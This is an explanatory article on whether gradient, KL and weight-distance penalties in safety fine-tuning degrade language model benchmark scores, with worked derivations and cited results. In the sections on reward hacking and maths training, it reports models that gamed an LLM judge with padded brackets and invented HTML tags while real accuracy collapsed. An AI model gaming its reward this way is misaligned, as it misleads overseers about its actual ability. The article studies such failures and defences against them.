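# Checking whether regularised fine-tuning degrades language model benchmark performance

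## What regularised fine-tuning is and why old benchmark scores stop applying

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, such as a maths problem with its solution or a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal.

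Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how far the model's output is from the target answers. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for the standard version, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the target answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

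The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. The training software computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed marking rule. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and IFEval has prompts with explicit instructions that a marker can check. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people quote those scores for as long as the model keeps its name.

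### The added penalty

To regularise a training run is to add a second term to the loss, which grows with some property the developer wants less of:

total loss = task loss + penalty strength × penalty

The developer chooses the penalty strength, written as λ, β or γ in papers. Assessing a regularised fine-tuning run involves three models. The original model is the one before the safety-motivated retraining, the regularised model is retrained with the penalty, and the plain fine-tuned model is retrained on the same data and schedule with the penalty strength set to zero.

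Four kinds of penalty account for most of the work:

- A parameter-gradient penalty grows with the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights, and so favours flat regions, where a small change in the weights barely alters the loss. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the gradient's squared length.
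- An input-gradient penalty grows with how strongly the loss or the output responds to small changes in the input, which for a language model means changes in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model.
- A KL penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, between the model's outputs and those of a reference model. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, write their total loss as a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a term of this kind.
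- A weight-distance penalty grows as the weights move away from their old values. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) has a refined version in which changes to important weights cost more.

### What developers want from it

One aim is resistance to adversarial prompts, which are inputs that an attacker has tuned to draw out bad behaviour. The method is to add an input-gradient penalty. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) traces this penalty to a 1991 method by Drucker and LeCun for improving performance on unseen data. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied it to adversarial attacks, penalising the output's gradient with respect to the input so that small changes in the input would not cause large changes in the output. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation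 Analysis* (2025) describes the same idea for language models. It is partly an inference that the protection carries over to adversarial prompts, because a jailbreak that rewrites a whole prompt is not a small change to the embeddings.

Developers also want safe behaviour to survive later fine-tuning by somebody else, but it often doesn't. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a response judged harmful. The rate rose from below 9% to above 96% for every model. Even fine-tuning on harmless instruction data made the models somewhat less safe. To counter this, they use a KL penalty that gets stronger when a training batch looks dangerous.

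Other defences act before the model reaches the person who might misuse it. *Booster* (2024) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training, measures how much that step would lower the loss on harmful examples, and adds the drop to the training loss as a penalty. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) simulates the same kind of step and uses a strength λ to weigh resistance to harmful updates against fitting the safety data. Nguyen and colleagues look for weights at which the harmful loss is flat, so that an attacker's gradients are small. Their update rule is nearly the same, and they note that it becomes *Booster*'s when the penalty strength stays constant.

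The remaining aim concerns reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can score well without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K with another language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the answers filled up with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% at the end. They argue that such exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, and that a parameter-gradient penalty steers training towards flatter ones.

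### The alignment tax

Safety training can cost a model some of its general ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give this alignment tax a definition simple enough to compute. Choose a suite of general benchmarks and a way of scoring it, and then:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A positive number means a loss. For the effect itself, they cite Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper (2022).

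In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went through supervised fine-tuning on safety data and then training on preferred and rejected answers. Its IFEval score fell 12.39 points, from 64.33 to 51.94.

The formula doesn't separate the possible causes of a tax. Sun and colleagues think that safety updates interfere with directions in weight space that support other abilities, but they also list data curation, badly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks as possible contributors. A developer who adds a penalty and then finds a tax of three points knows that the whole retraining lowered the score by three points, but not how much of that drop is due to the penalty.

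### Why the scores need measuring again

A benchmark score is a fact about one set of weights. Fine-tuning produces another set, and when the developer fine-tunes the whole model, every weight may have moved. Sun and colleagues give the arithmetic for what happens to an ability that nobody was training. Let g be the gradient of the loss on some other task, coding for instance, and let Δθ be the change in the weights. For a small change,

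change in coding loss ≈ g · Δθ

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. The result is zero only if the update happens to lie at right angles to g. It can be negative, in which case the model's coding improves. None of the four penalties enforces the right angle. Sun and colleagues call KL penalties and similar anchors "soft constraints": they shrink the update or discourage drift, and the part of the update that does the damage can remain.

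The figures a developer watches during training don't help much either. Training loss is measured on the fine-tuning examples and attack success rate on harmful requests, so both can look excellent while other abilities get worse. When Sun and colleagues gave the same Qwen model only the supervised stage, its safety scores rose and its score on the science benchmark GPQA stayed at 34.18, but its IFEval score fell by seven points. Rerunning only GPQA would have missed that drop.

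A KL penalty does not close this gap, because it penalises changes in the model's behaviour only on the text used to compute it. Goel and colleagues compute theirs on prompts from the fine-tuning data, so a drift in the model's answers to chemistry questions adds nothing to the penalty unless that data includes chemistry questions.

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions with a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the base model, at strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The weak settings barely changed how much the model forgot, and stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring earlier abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a KL penalty gave the least forgetting of the methods tried, but the researchers computed it on examples of the earlier tasks, either real or generated by a frozen copy of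 the model. The two results are consistent if the penalty's effect depends mainly on the text used to compute it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task alone, reliably predicted how much a model forgot, whichever training method they used. If that held everywhere, developers could estimate the damage from the KL divergence and skip the benchmarks. But the clearest demonstration used a toy problem with images of digits, and the relationship is weaker in real language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on non-target tasks, which leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive for one training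 dataset and often negative for another, though each correlation was based on only six data points. A large KL divergence is a decent warning sign of forgetting, but developers still need to run the benchmarks when it is small.

### Small penalties and low-rank updates

A developer might still object that rerunning the benchmarks would be wasted effort because the penalty was tiny or the retraining changed only a small add-on to the model.

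A tiny penalty makes the regularised model similar to the plain fine-tuned model, not to the original, and plain fine-tuning can itself lower benchmark scores. A small penalty strength also does not guarantee a small effect, because the effect depends on the scale of the term it multiplies. *Forgetting in Language Models* used a KL penalty with a strength of 10. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) used a different penalty, and a strength of 0.01 was enough to improve the average prediction of Wiki text at every adapter size from rank 16 up. Although this change was an improvement, it meant the old figure no longer applied.

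Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to them. The rank, often 8 or 16, limits how complicated the addition can be. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained BERT-base, a small, old language model, on several tasks in a row. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 19.9% on average with full fine-tuning and by 0.6% with LoRA, although LoRA finished with lower overall accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* also reports that LoRA tends to forget less, but treats the remaining drops as a critical problem.

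With newer models, LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning can vanish or reverse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 LoRA run on coding data did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on two coding benchmarks. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen two-stage safety training, its IFEval score fell to 29.39 with LoRA, against 51.94 with full fine-tuning. Some of that gap may come from the learning rate, which they set a hundred times higher for LoRA. But on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, with preference training alone, LoRA scored much higher than full fine-tuning, at 58.99 against 41.22.

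So the low-rank update was sometimes safer and sometimes worse, and the rank did not predict which. None of these runs used a gradient penalty, so there is even less evidence for predicting how a low-rank run with one would turn out.

### What a check has to find out

A check on a regularised model has three questions to answer.

1. Did scores fall? This calls for fresh scores from the original model and the regularised model on the same benchmarks, with the same prompts and the same marking.
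2. Did the penalty cause the fall? Only the plain fine-tuned model can settle this. If it fell just as far, the blame lies with the data or the training schedule.
3. Is the robustness gain more than a side effect of the fall? A model that can no longer follow instructions will also fail to follow harmful ones. The Qwen model that dropped to 29.39 on IFEval scored a perfect 100 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

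## How each kind of penalty could cost a model ability

The four penalties push the weights in different directions, so they should not all damage the same abilities. Short calculations show where each one pushes hardest. They suggest which benchmarks to run first, but they can't predict how many points a model with billions of weights will lose.

### The parameter-gradient penalty, step by step

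Let L be the task loss, θ the list of weights and ∇L the gradient. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, write the penalised loss as

L + (γ/2)‖∇L‖²

where γ is the penalty strength and ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the gradient, meaning the sum of the squares of its entries.

Training on this total requires the gradient of the penalty term. Take one entry of ∇L and call it u. The derivative of u² with respect to any weight is 2u times the rate at which u changes when that weight changes. These rates are the second derivatives of the loss, and the matrix that holds all of them is the Hessian, H, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Summing over the entries gives 2H∇L, and the factor γ/2 turns that into

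gradient of the penalty = γH∇L

For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, far too many to store. But training needs only the product H∇L, and two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate it. If the weights move by a small amount ε∇L, the gradient changes by roughly εH∇L, so

H∇L ≈ [∇L(θ + ε∇L) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

This is a finite-difference estimate. One training step then runs as follows:

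1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights slightly uphill, to θ + εg.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new position, on the same batch, and call it g′.
4. Put the weights back and form the combined gradient, g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.
5. Subtract the combined gradient, times the learning rate, from the weights.

Many developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In that case, Adam receives the combined gradient instead of the ordinary one. Ackermann and colleagues do this for language models. As precautions, they move only the weights inside the transformer blocks in step 2 and clip both gradients so that a spike cannot destabilise the run.

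The choice of ε can affect the trained model as well as the accuracy of the estimate, so two runs with the same γ but different ε are not quite the same experiment. If ε is too small, g and g′ are almost equal and the subtraction becomes numerically unstable. If it is larger, the formula averages the curvature over a stretch of the loss surface instead of measuring it at one point. Karakida and colleagues got their best accuracy on image classifiers with fairly large values, around 0.1, and those runs beat runs that used the exact product. Ackermann and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well for language models.

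Published penalty strengths are also hard to compare, because papers handle factors of two differently. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, omit the factor of one half and write the penalty as μ‖∇L‖², so their μ is equivalent to a γ twice as large. Ackermann and colleagues print an update that multiplies the finite difference by γ/2, but their pseudocode multiplies it by γ. Their maths experiments set both γ and ε to 0.001, so the combined gradient is g′ under the pseudocode and the average of g and g′ under the printed equation.

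Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a popular method for finding flat regions, uses g′ alone. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, treat SAM as a special case of the gradient penalty. They penalise the gradient's length without squaring it, which makes the push λH∇L/‖∇L‖. Unlike the push from the squared penalty, this one doesn't fade as the gradient shrinks, so the same λ can again give quite different strengths.

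### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, with loss

L = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

The minimum is at a = b = 0. The curvature is 10 along a, the sharp direction, and 0.1 along b, the flat one. Both weights start at 1, and γ is 0.1.

| | Sharp direction (a) | Flat direction (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | 10 | 0.1 |
| Added by the penalty | 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
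| Combined gradient | 20 | 0.101 |

The penalty doubles the push along a, the sharp direction, and adds only one per cent to the push along b, so it acts almost entirely on a.

The finite-difference estimate gives the same answer. With ε = 0.01, step 2 moves the weights to 1.1 and 1.001, where the gradient components are 11 and 0.1001. Subtracting the original gradient leaves 1 and 0.0001. Dividing by ε gives 100 and 0.01, and multiplying by γ gives 10 and 0.001. The match is exact because the curvature is constant in this example. Karakida and colleagues prove the general result for linear models with squared error. In a real network the curvature varies with the weights, so the match is only approximate.

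At the minimum both entries of the gradient are zero, so the penalty and its gradient are also zero. For any loss, the penalty's gradient, γH∇L, is zero wherever the full gradient ∇L is zero, so the penalty does not move an existing minimum. Barrett and Dherin show that the original and penalised losses have the same global minima, and that local minima of the original loss are also local minima of the penalised loss. *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (2022) adds that the penalty loses its influence as training approaches any minimum.

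That doesn't guarantee the penalty is harmless, partly because fine-tuning often stops well short of a minimum, and partly because a large network has many minima that training could reach.

### Reaching a different minimum

Barrett and Dherin use a model with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab. If the only training example has an output equal to its input, every pair with ab = 1 fits it perfectly. The curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 for a = 1, b = 1 and about 16 for a = 4, b = 0.25, so the penalty shifts the path of training towards the first pair.

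Both solutions fit the training example equally well. But if an older ability, absent from the fine-tuning data, depended on a staying near 4, a run that finished near a = 1 would wreck that ability while the training loss stayed at zero. Whether this happens in a language model depends on how much its old skills rely on the same weights, which can't be determined from the penalty's formula.

The reward can also be wrong in a flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favour such a region and might then even cause reward hacking. They did not see this in their experiments.

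The plain fine-tuned model also shows some of this effect. Barrett and Dherin prove that ordinary gradient descent with learning rate h behaves approximately as if the loss included an extra term, (h/4)‖∇L‖². In their two-weight model, larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller a² + b². A developer who changes the learning rate along with the penalty therefore changes two sources of flatness.

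### Slower learning and instability

The penalty also increases curvature most in the directions where it is already high. Along a direction with curvature c, the penalised loss near a minimum has curvature c + γc². In the two-weight example, this raises the curvature from 10 to 20 in the sharp direction, but only from 0.1 to 0.101 in the flat one.

Gradient descent becomes unstable when the largest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, a rule that *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) uses to explain why training leaves sharp minima. The penalty therefore lowers the highest stable learning rate here from 0.2 to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.15, the plain run converges, while the penalised run doubles its error along a at every step. Halving the learning rate to 0.075 makes the penalised run converge, but it also roughly halves the speed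 along b, where the penalty barely speeds up training. The plain run needs about 46 steps to halve its distance from the minimum along b, and the penalised run needs about 91. If both runs stop after the same number of steps, the penalised model has learned less of any ability that depends on b.

Training can also slow down at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The penalty is also zero there and grows as the weights move away, which slows their escape. If the downhill direction has curvature −5 and γ is 0.1, the penalised curvature is −5 + 0.1 × 25 = −2.5, so the weights escape at half the speed. At a curvature of −10, the two terms cancel and the escape stalls. *Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024) reports a similar problem for SAM, which is more likely than ordinary training to get stuck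 at saddle points and needs a smaller learning rate to converge reliably.

Zhao and colleagues found a more practical problem with Adam. They trained Vision Transformers, a family of image classifiers, with and without learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of starting with tiny steps and increasing them gradually. For the largest model, the penalty lowered the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 18.72% to 16.11% without warm-up, but raised it from 10.83% to 12.36% with warm-up. They attribute this to the penalty shrinking gradients quickly early in training, while Adam is still building its record of gradient sizes, which makes its step sizes erratic.

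The remedy was to phase the penalty in. Of the three schedules tested, the best left the penalty off until warm-up ended. The problem didn't occur with the smallest model on CIFAR-10, and the largest showed almost no difference on CIFAR-100. These were also image models trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to a language model that starts from well-trained weights. But if a regularised language model does badly after a run with Adam and warm-up, the schedule is an obvious thing to check.

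Computing the second gradient also takes extra computation. Karakida and colleagues count about six matrix multiplications per layer for the finite-difference method, against three for ordinary training and nine for the exact calculation. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer who fixes the computing budget instead of the number of steps would therefore give the regularised model roughly half as many updates. In reinforcement learning, the second gradient adds little to the total time. Ackermann and colleagues' updates took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers for each update took 7.4 seconds.

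### Penalising small batches or single examples

The result about minima applies only to the full gradient, averaged over all the training data. The gradient on one batch is generally not zero at the overall minimum, because the gradients of different examples point in different directions and cancel only on average.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact difference:

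average of ‖batch gradient‖² = ‖full gradient‖² + average of ‖batch gradient − full gradient‖²

The last term measures how much the gradient differs between batches, and it can be large at a minimum of the original loss. A penalty on batch gradients can therefore move the minimum.

Penalising the squared gradient of each example can make a model fit some examples worse, as happens in a model with one weight w and two training examples. The first example's loss, 3w²/2, is lowest at w = 0, and the second's, (w − 4)²/2, is lowest at w = 4. Their average is lowest at w = 1, where the two gradients are 3 and −3. Adding γ/2 times the average of the two squared gradients, with γ = 0.1, moves the minimum to w = 0.88. This improves the fit to the first example, whose loss is sharper, and worsens the fit to the second.

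This matters less with larger batches. According to *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025), the disagreement term is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples in the batch. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, a penalty on single-example gradients includes about 260 times as much of this term as a penalty on batches of 256. The code can also change the penalty, because software often splits a large batch into pieces to fit it into memory. Computing the penalty on each piece gives a different objective from computing it on the combined gradient. Ackermann and colleagues' pseudocode uses the combined gradient.

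*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022) reports that penalising gradients on small pieces of a batch nearly recovered the accuracy of small-batch training for image classifiers, but also made training less stable, with random drops in performance.

Smith and colleagues note an exception when the model fits every training example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero and the gradients cannot differ. Language models rarely fit their data this well without memorising it, because most prompts have several reasonable continuations. Examples that conflict with the majority, such as exceptions to a rule, seem most at risk of being learned less well, though which ones are affected would depend on their curvature.

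### The input-gradient penalty

An input-gradient penalty limits ability more directly, because it discourages the model from responding to its input, which a useful model has to do. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would minimise the penalty but be useless.

Take a model that receives a number x and predicts wx, when the right answer is x itself. The best weight is plainly 1. If x has mean zero and variance 1, half the average squared error is (w − 1)²/2. The output moves by w for each unit of change in the input, so a penalty on that sensitivity is λw²/2, and the total is

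(w − 1)²/2 + λw²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives (w − 1) + λw = 0, so w = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.25 the best weight is 0.8, and every prediction comes out a fifth too small. More data and longer training don't help, because 0.8 minimises the penalised loss. In return, a disturbance in the input moves the output by a fifth less.

This calculation penalises the output's sensitivity to x, but some methods penalise the loss's sensitivity instead. Without randomness in the targets, that penalty vanishes at w = 1, because the error is zero and the loss does not respond to small changes in x. With any randomness, the error never reaches zero, so the penalty shrinks w again. Text contains a lot of randomness, so the shrinkage probably applies to language models under either penalty.

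In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 84.19% to 77.78%, while accuracy under a strong attack rose from zero to 51.58%. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images without a gradient penalty, gave 77.20% on ordinary images and 56.12% under attack. Both methods lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount, so much of the drop may come from robustness itself rather than the particular penalty.

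The same researchers found that when a network used ReLU activations, which have a corner at zero, the penalty barely improved robustness and ordinary accuracy fell sharply. The same network trained well with a smooth activation. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) similarly reports that changing the activation function can make an ineffective penalty on the weights' gradients useful. Llama and Qwen models use a smooth activation, so this failure is less of a worry for them.

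A penalty can also be made so strong that the model loses ability for no added benefit. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) uses a different stability penalty in a language model and compares models trained at a range of strengths. The smallest nonzero strengths gave most of the gain in robustness, while larger ones added nothing and could gradually reduce it. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes a "Gram penalty" whose strength sets the balance between performance on clean and perturbed prompts. *RobustVLA* (2025), which applies an input-gradient penalty to models that control robots, caps the penalty to keep it from becoming too large.

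### Tasks that turn on one token

If an input-gradient penalty makes a language model less sensitive to its input, the tasks most likely to suffer are those where one token decides the answer. For example, replacing "always" with "never" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, changing a 3 to an 8 changes the solution to a sum, and one wrong variable name can break a program.

A penalty on sensitivity could cause a model to lose ability where its output has to change a lot over a short distance. Suppose its score for an answer must rise from −3 to 3 when one token replaces another. If the two tokens' embeddings are 2 units apart, the score has to rise by an average of 3 per unit along the line between them. If they are half a unit apart, it has to rise by 12 per unit. A penalty on squared sensitivity would count the second slope sixteen times as heavily as the first.

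However, there are good reasons to doubt this hypothesis. The penalty usually applies at the embeddings of real tokens and not in the gaps between them. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty without hurting the answer by being flat around "always" and "never" and steep in between. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives the discreteness of tokens as one reason why robustness methods from computer vision are difficult to transfer to language models. The penalty might also mostly remove sensitivity to tokens that shouldn't matter, such as stray punctuation, in which case scores could go up.

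### Penalties that hold the model near a reference

A KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference model instead of towards insensitivity. In the single-weight example, let the reference predict w₀x, and let both models spread their predictions around that value in a bell curve with variance 1. The average KL divergence is then (w − w₀)²/2, and the total becomes

(w − 1)²/2 + β(w − w₀)²/2

with its minimum at w = (1 + βw₀)/(1 + β). If the reference already had the ability, w₀ is 1 and the best weight is still 1, at any penalty strength. If the ability is new, w₀ is 0 and a strength of 0.25 gives 0.8 again. An input-gradient penalty of the same strength would give 0.8 in both cases.

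So a KL penalty can preserve old abilities while slowing new learning. It preserves old faults just as well. If the reference model complied with harmful requests, the penalty discourages the refusals the developer is trying to teach. The experiments on forgetting showed that the penalty preserves behaviour only on the kind of text used to compute it.

Ackermann and colleagues write that in practice the KL penalty slows training and limits how much a model can learn. They note that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, although the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability. Some developers loosen the penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the current model. Ackermann and colleagues' analysis is that, if training converges each time, ten rounds of this have the same optimum as one run with a tenth of the penalty strength. The penalty then protects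 the original model's abilities much less than you would expect from its stated strength.

A weight-distance penalty directly penalises moving the weights away from their pretrained values, θ₀. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the form (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² and splits each update into an ordinary gradient step and a step back towards θ₀. Suppose the new task's minimum lies at distance 1 from θ₀ along each of two directions, a sharp one with curvature 10 and a flat one with curvature 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the weights settle 99% of the way to the minimum in the sharp direction but only halfway in the flat one. The parameter-gradient penalty had nearly all its effect in the sharp direction, so the two penalties should leave different parts of a new skill incompletely learned.

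### What to look for

The following table lists predictions to be tested, not measured results.

| Penalty | Likely loss | Benchmark type that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-gradient, on large batches | Less progress on the new task in the same number of steps; changes to old abilities from reaching a different minimum | Unseen questions from the fine-tuning task, scored at several points in training; a broad set of tasks absent from the fine-tuning data |
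| Parameter-gradient, on single examples or small batches | Uneven losses on examples that conflict with the majority | Broad knowledge tests such as MMLU, with scores split by subject; questions about exceptions to rules |
| Input-gradient | A weaker response to a single decisive token | Pairs of questions that differ in one negation, digit or variable name; school maths; coding |
| KL | Slow learning of behaviour far from the reference model; drift in old abilities that the penalty's text does not cover | Unseen questions from the fine-tuning task; old abilities on unrelated kinds of text |
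| Weight-distance | Incomplete learning of skills that need large moves in flat directions | Unseen questions from the fine-tuning task, especially its harder or rarer cases |

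## What gradient penalties have done to benchmark scores

Published measurements show few of the losses these calculations suggest. But most of the experiments could not have found them, because the researchers tested each model only on the task it had just learned.

### Maths training with a parameter-gradient penalty

In the most direct comparison, Ackermann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, with no penalty, a KL penalty or a parameter-gradient penalty. In one set of runs, a fixed rule checked the final answer; in the other, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model judged it. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions answered correctly.

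| | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Plain fine-tuned model | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The results for the trained 0.5B models are averages of three runs. With the rule-based reward, the standard deviations were at most 1.2 points, so the gradient penalty's 4.1-point lead over plain fine-tuning is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.5B results include no measure of spread, so their 2.8-point gap is less certain.

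The gaps are much larger with the judge because the plain models learned to get undeserved high scores from it, and the penalty mostly prevented that. A developer with a reliable marking rule should expect a gain closer to three or four points.

The original 0.5B model scored 3.0%, probably more because it had trouble with the answer format than because it had trouble with arithmetic. The prompt asked for answers inside particular tags, so some of the improvement in every trained model may just come from learning to use them.

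The one measured drawback of the gradient penalty was that the regularised 0.5B model followed the required format slightly less well than the plain one. The reward gave up to 3 points for format, including exact whitespace and matching tags, and up to 2 points for a correct answer, so a model could score quite well with a wrong answer in the right format. Ackermann and colleagues see the plain model's attention to format as a kind of reward hacking, and on that view the trade is a good one, but weaker formatting could matter to a developer whose software has to parse the answers.

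They also trained the 1.5B model on MATH, a set of harder problems, with a rule-based reward. Its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without a penalty and to 57.6% with the gradient penalty. To see where the difference came from, they grouped the test questions by the original model's accuracy on questions of the same subject and level.

| Original model's accuracy on such questions | Original | Plain, step 250 | Plain, step 1,000 | Regularised, step 250 | Regularised, step 1,000 |
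|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 31.9 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 49.1 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 68.0 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Over 80% | 83.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

At step 250 the two models were within a point of each other in every difficulty group. After that the plain model got worse on everything except the easiest questions, while the regularised model kept improving slightly. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the penalty stops the model from concentrating on easy questions. The plain model's largest drop, 2.3 points, was in the second-easiest group, which does not fully fit that conclusion.

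Stopping the plain run at step 250 would have avoided this decline. The plain model would still have scored below the regularised model in every group, but by only 0.3 to 2.8 points. Comparing the runs at only one late step can therefore lead readers to credit the penalty with preventing damage that early stopping would also have prevented.

### How fair the comparison was

Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the gradient penalty's strength in the maths runs, but took a conservative value from their other experiments. They tried two learning rates for both the plain and the gradient-penalised runs, and the penalised runs ended up with the higher one, 5 × 10⁻⁶ against 3 × 10⁻⁶. The results therefore can't show whether the penalty slows learning at a fixed learning rate. The KL penalty's strength was also untuned, so its 7.9-point deficit on the 0.5B model may partly reflect a poor setting.

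The researchers used a grid search in their experiments on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They trained a reward model on GPT-4.1-Nano's choices between pairs of answers, then used it to score answers during reinforcement learning. To evaluate the models, they had GPT-4.1-Nano compare each model's answers with reference answers. The 3B model won 26.3% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The order was the same for the 0.5B and 1.5B models, but the gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty was less than two percentage points.

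Tuning the penalty strength gives any penalised run an advantage over the plain run, which has no strength to tune. But this can't explain much of the 3B result, because the researchers list only one gradient-penalty strength and two KL strengths for that model. They also repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline twice with new random seeds. The gradient penalty beat the ordinary KL penalty each time, but in one of the three runs a KL penalty with a periodically updated reference model scored 42.4%, against 40.2% for the gradient penalty.

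Scores fell when the gradient penalty was too strong. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a Pythia model with a billion weights had win rates of 48.7%, 58.4%, 55.5% and 47.6% as the penalty's strength rose from 0.0003 to 0.01. At ten times the best strength, the win rate was almost eleven points lower, although each figure comes from a single run. A tuned KL penalty did better, reaching 62.2% in the paper's main summarisation comparison, but those runs may have differed in other ways.

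Every test in the main results and appendices uses unseen prompts from the same task as the training data. Ackermann and colleagues knew that reinforcement learning can lower scores on standard benchmarks, because they mention in an appendix that the InstructGPT team mixed pretraining text into its training to prevent this. But nobody has checked whether the model that gained 2.8 points on MATH got worse at coding or history.

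### Flattening the loss on harmful examples

Nguyen and colleagues apply flatness to the harmful examples alone. Their method, Antibody, penalises the largest fall in the harmful loss that an attacker could achieve by moving the weights a distance ρ. For a small ρ,

largest fall ≈ ρ‖∇L_harm‖

so this is close to a parameter-gradient penalty on harmful text. Ordinary text does not appear in the penalty, and it should lose out only where it depends on the same weights.

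They measure usefulness by fine-tuning accuracy. They first give a model safety training with the penalty, then fine-tune it on a customer's dataset (by default 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful) and test it on the customer's task. This measures how well the defended model learns something new, but not how the defence affected the abilities it already had.

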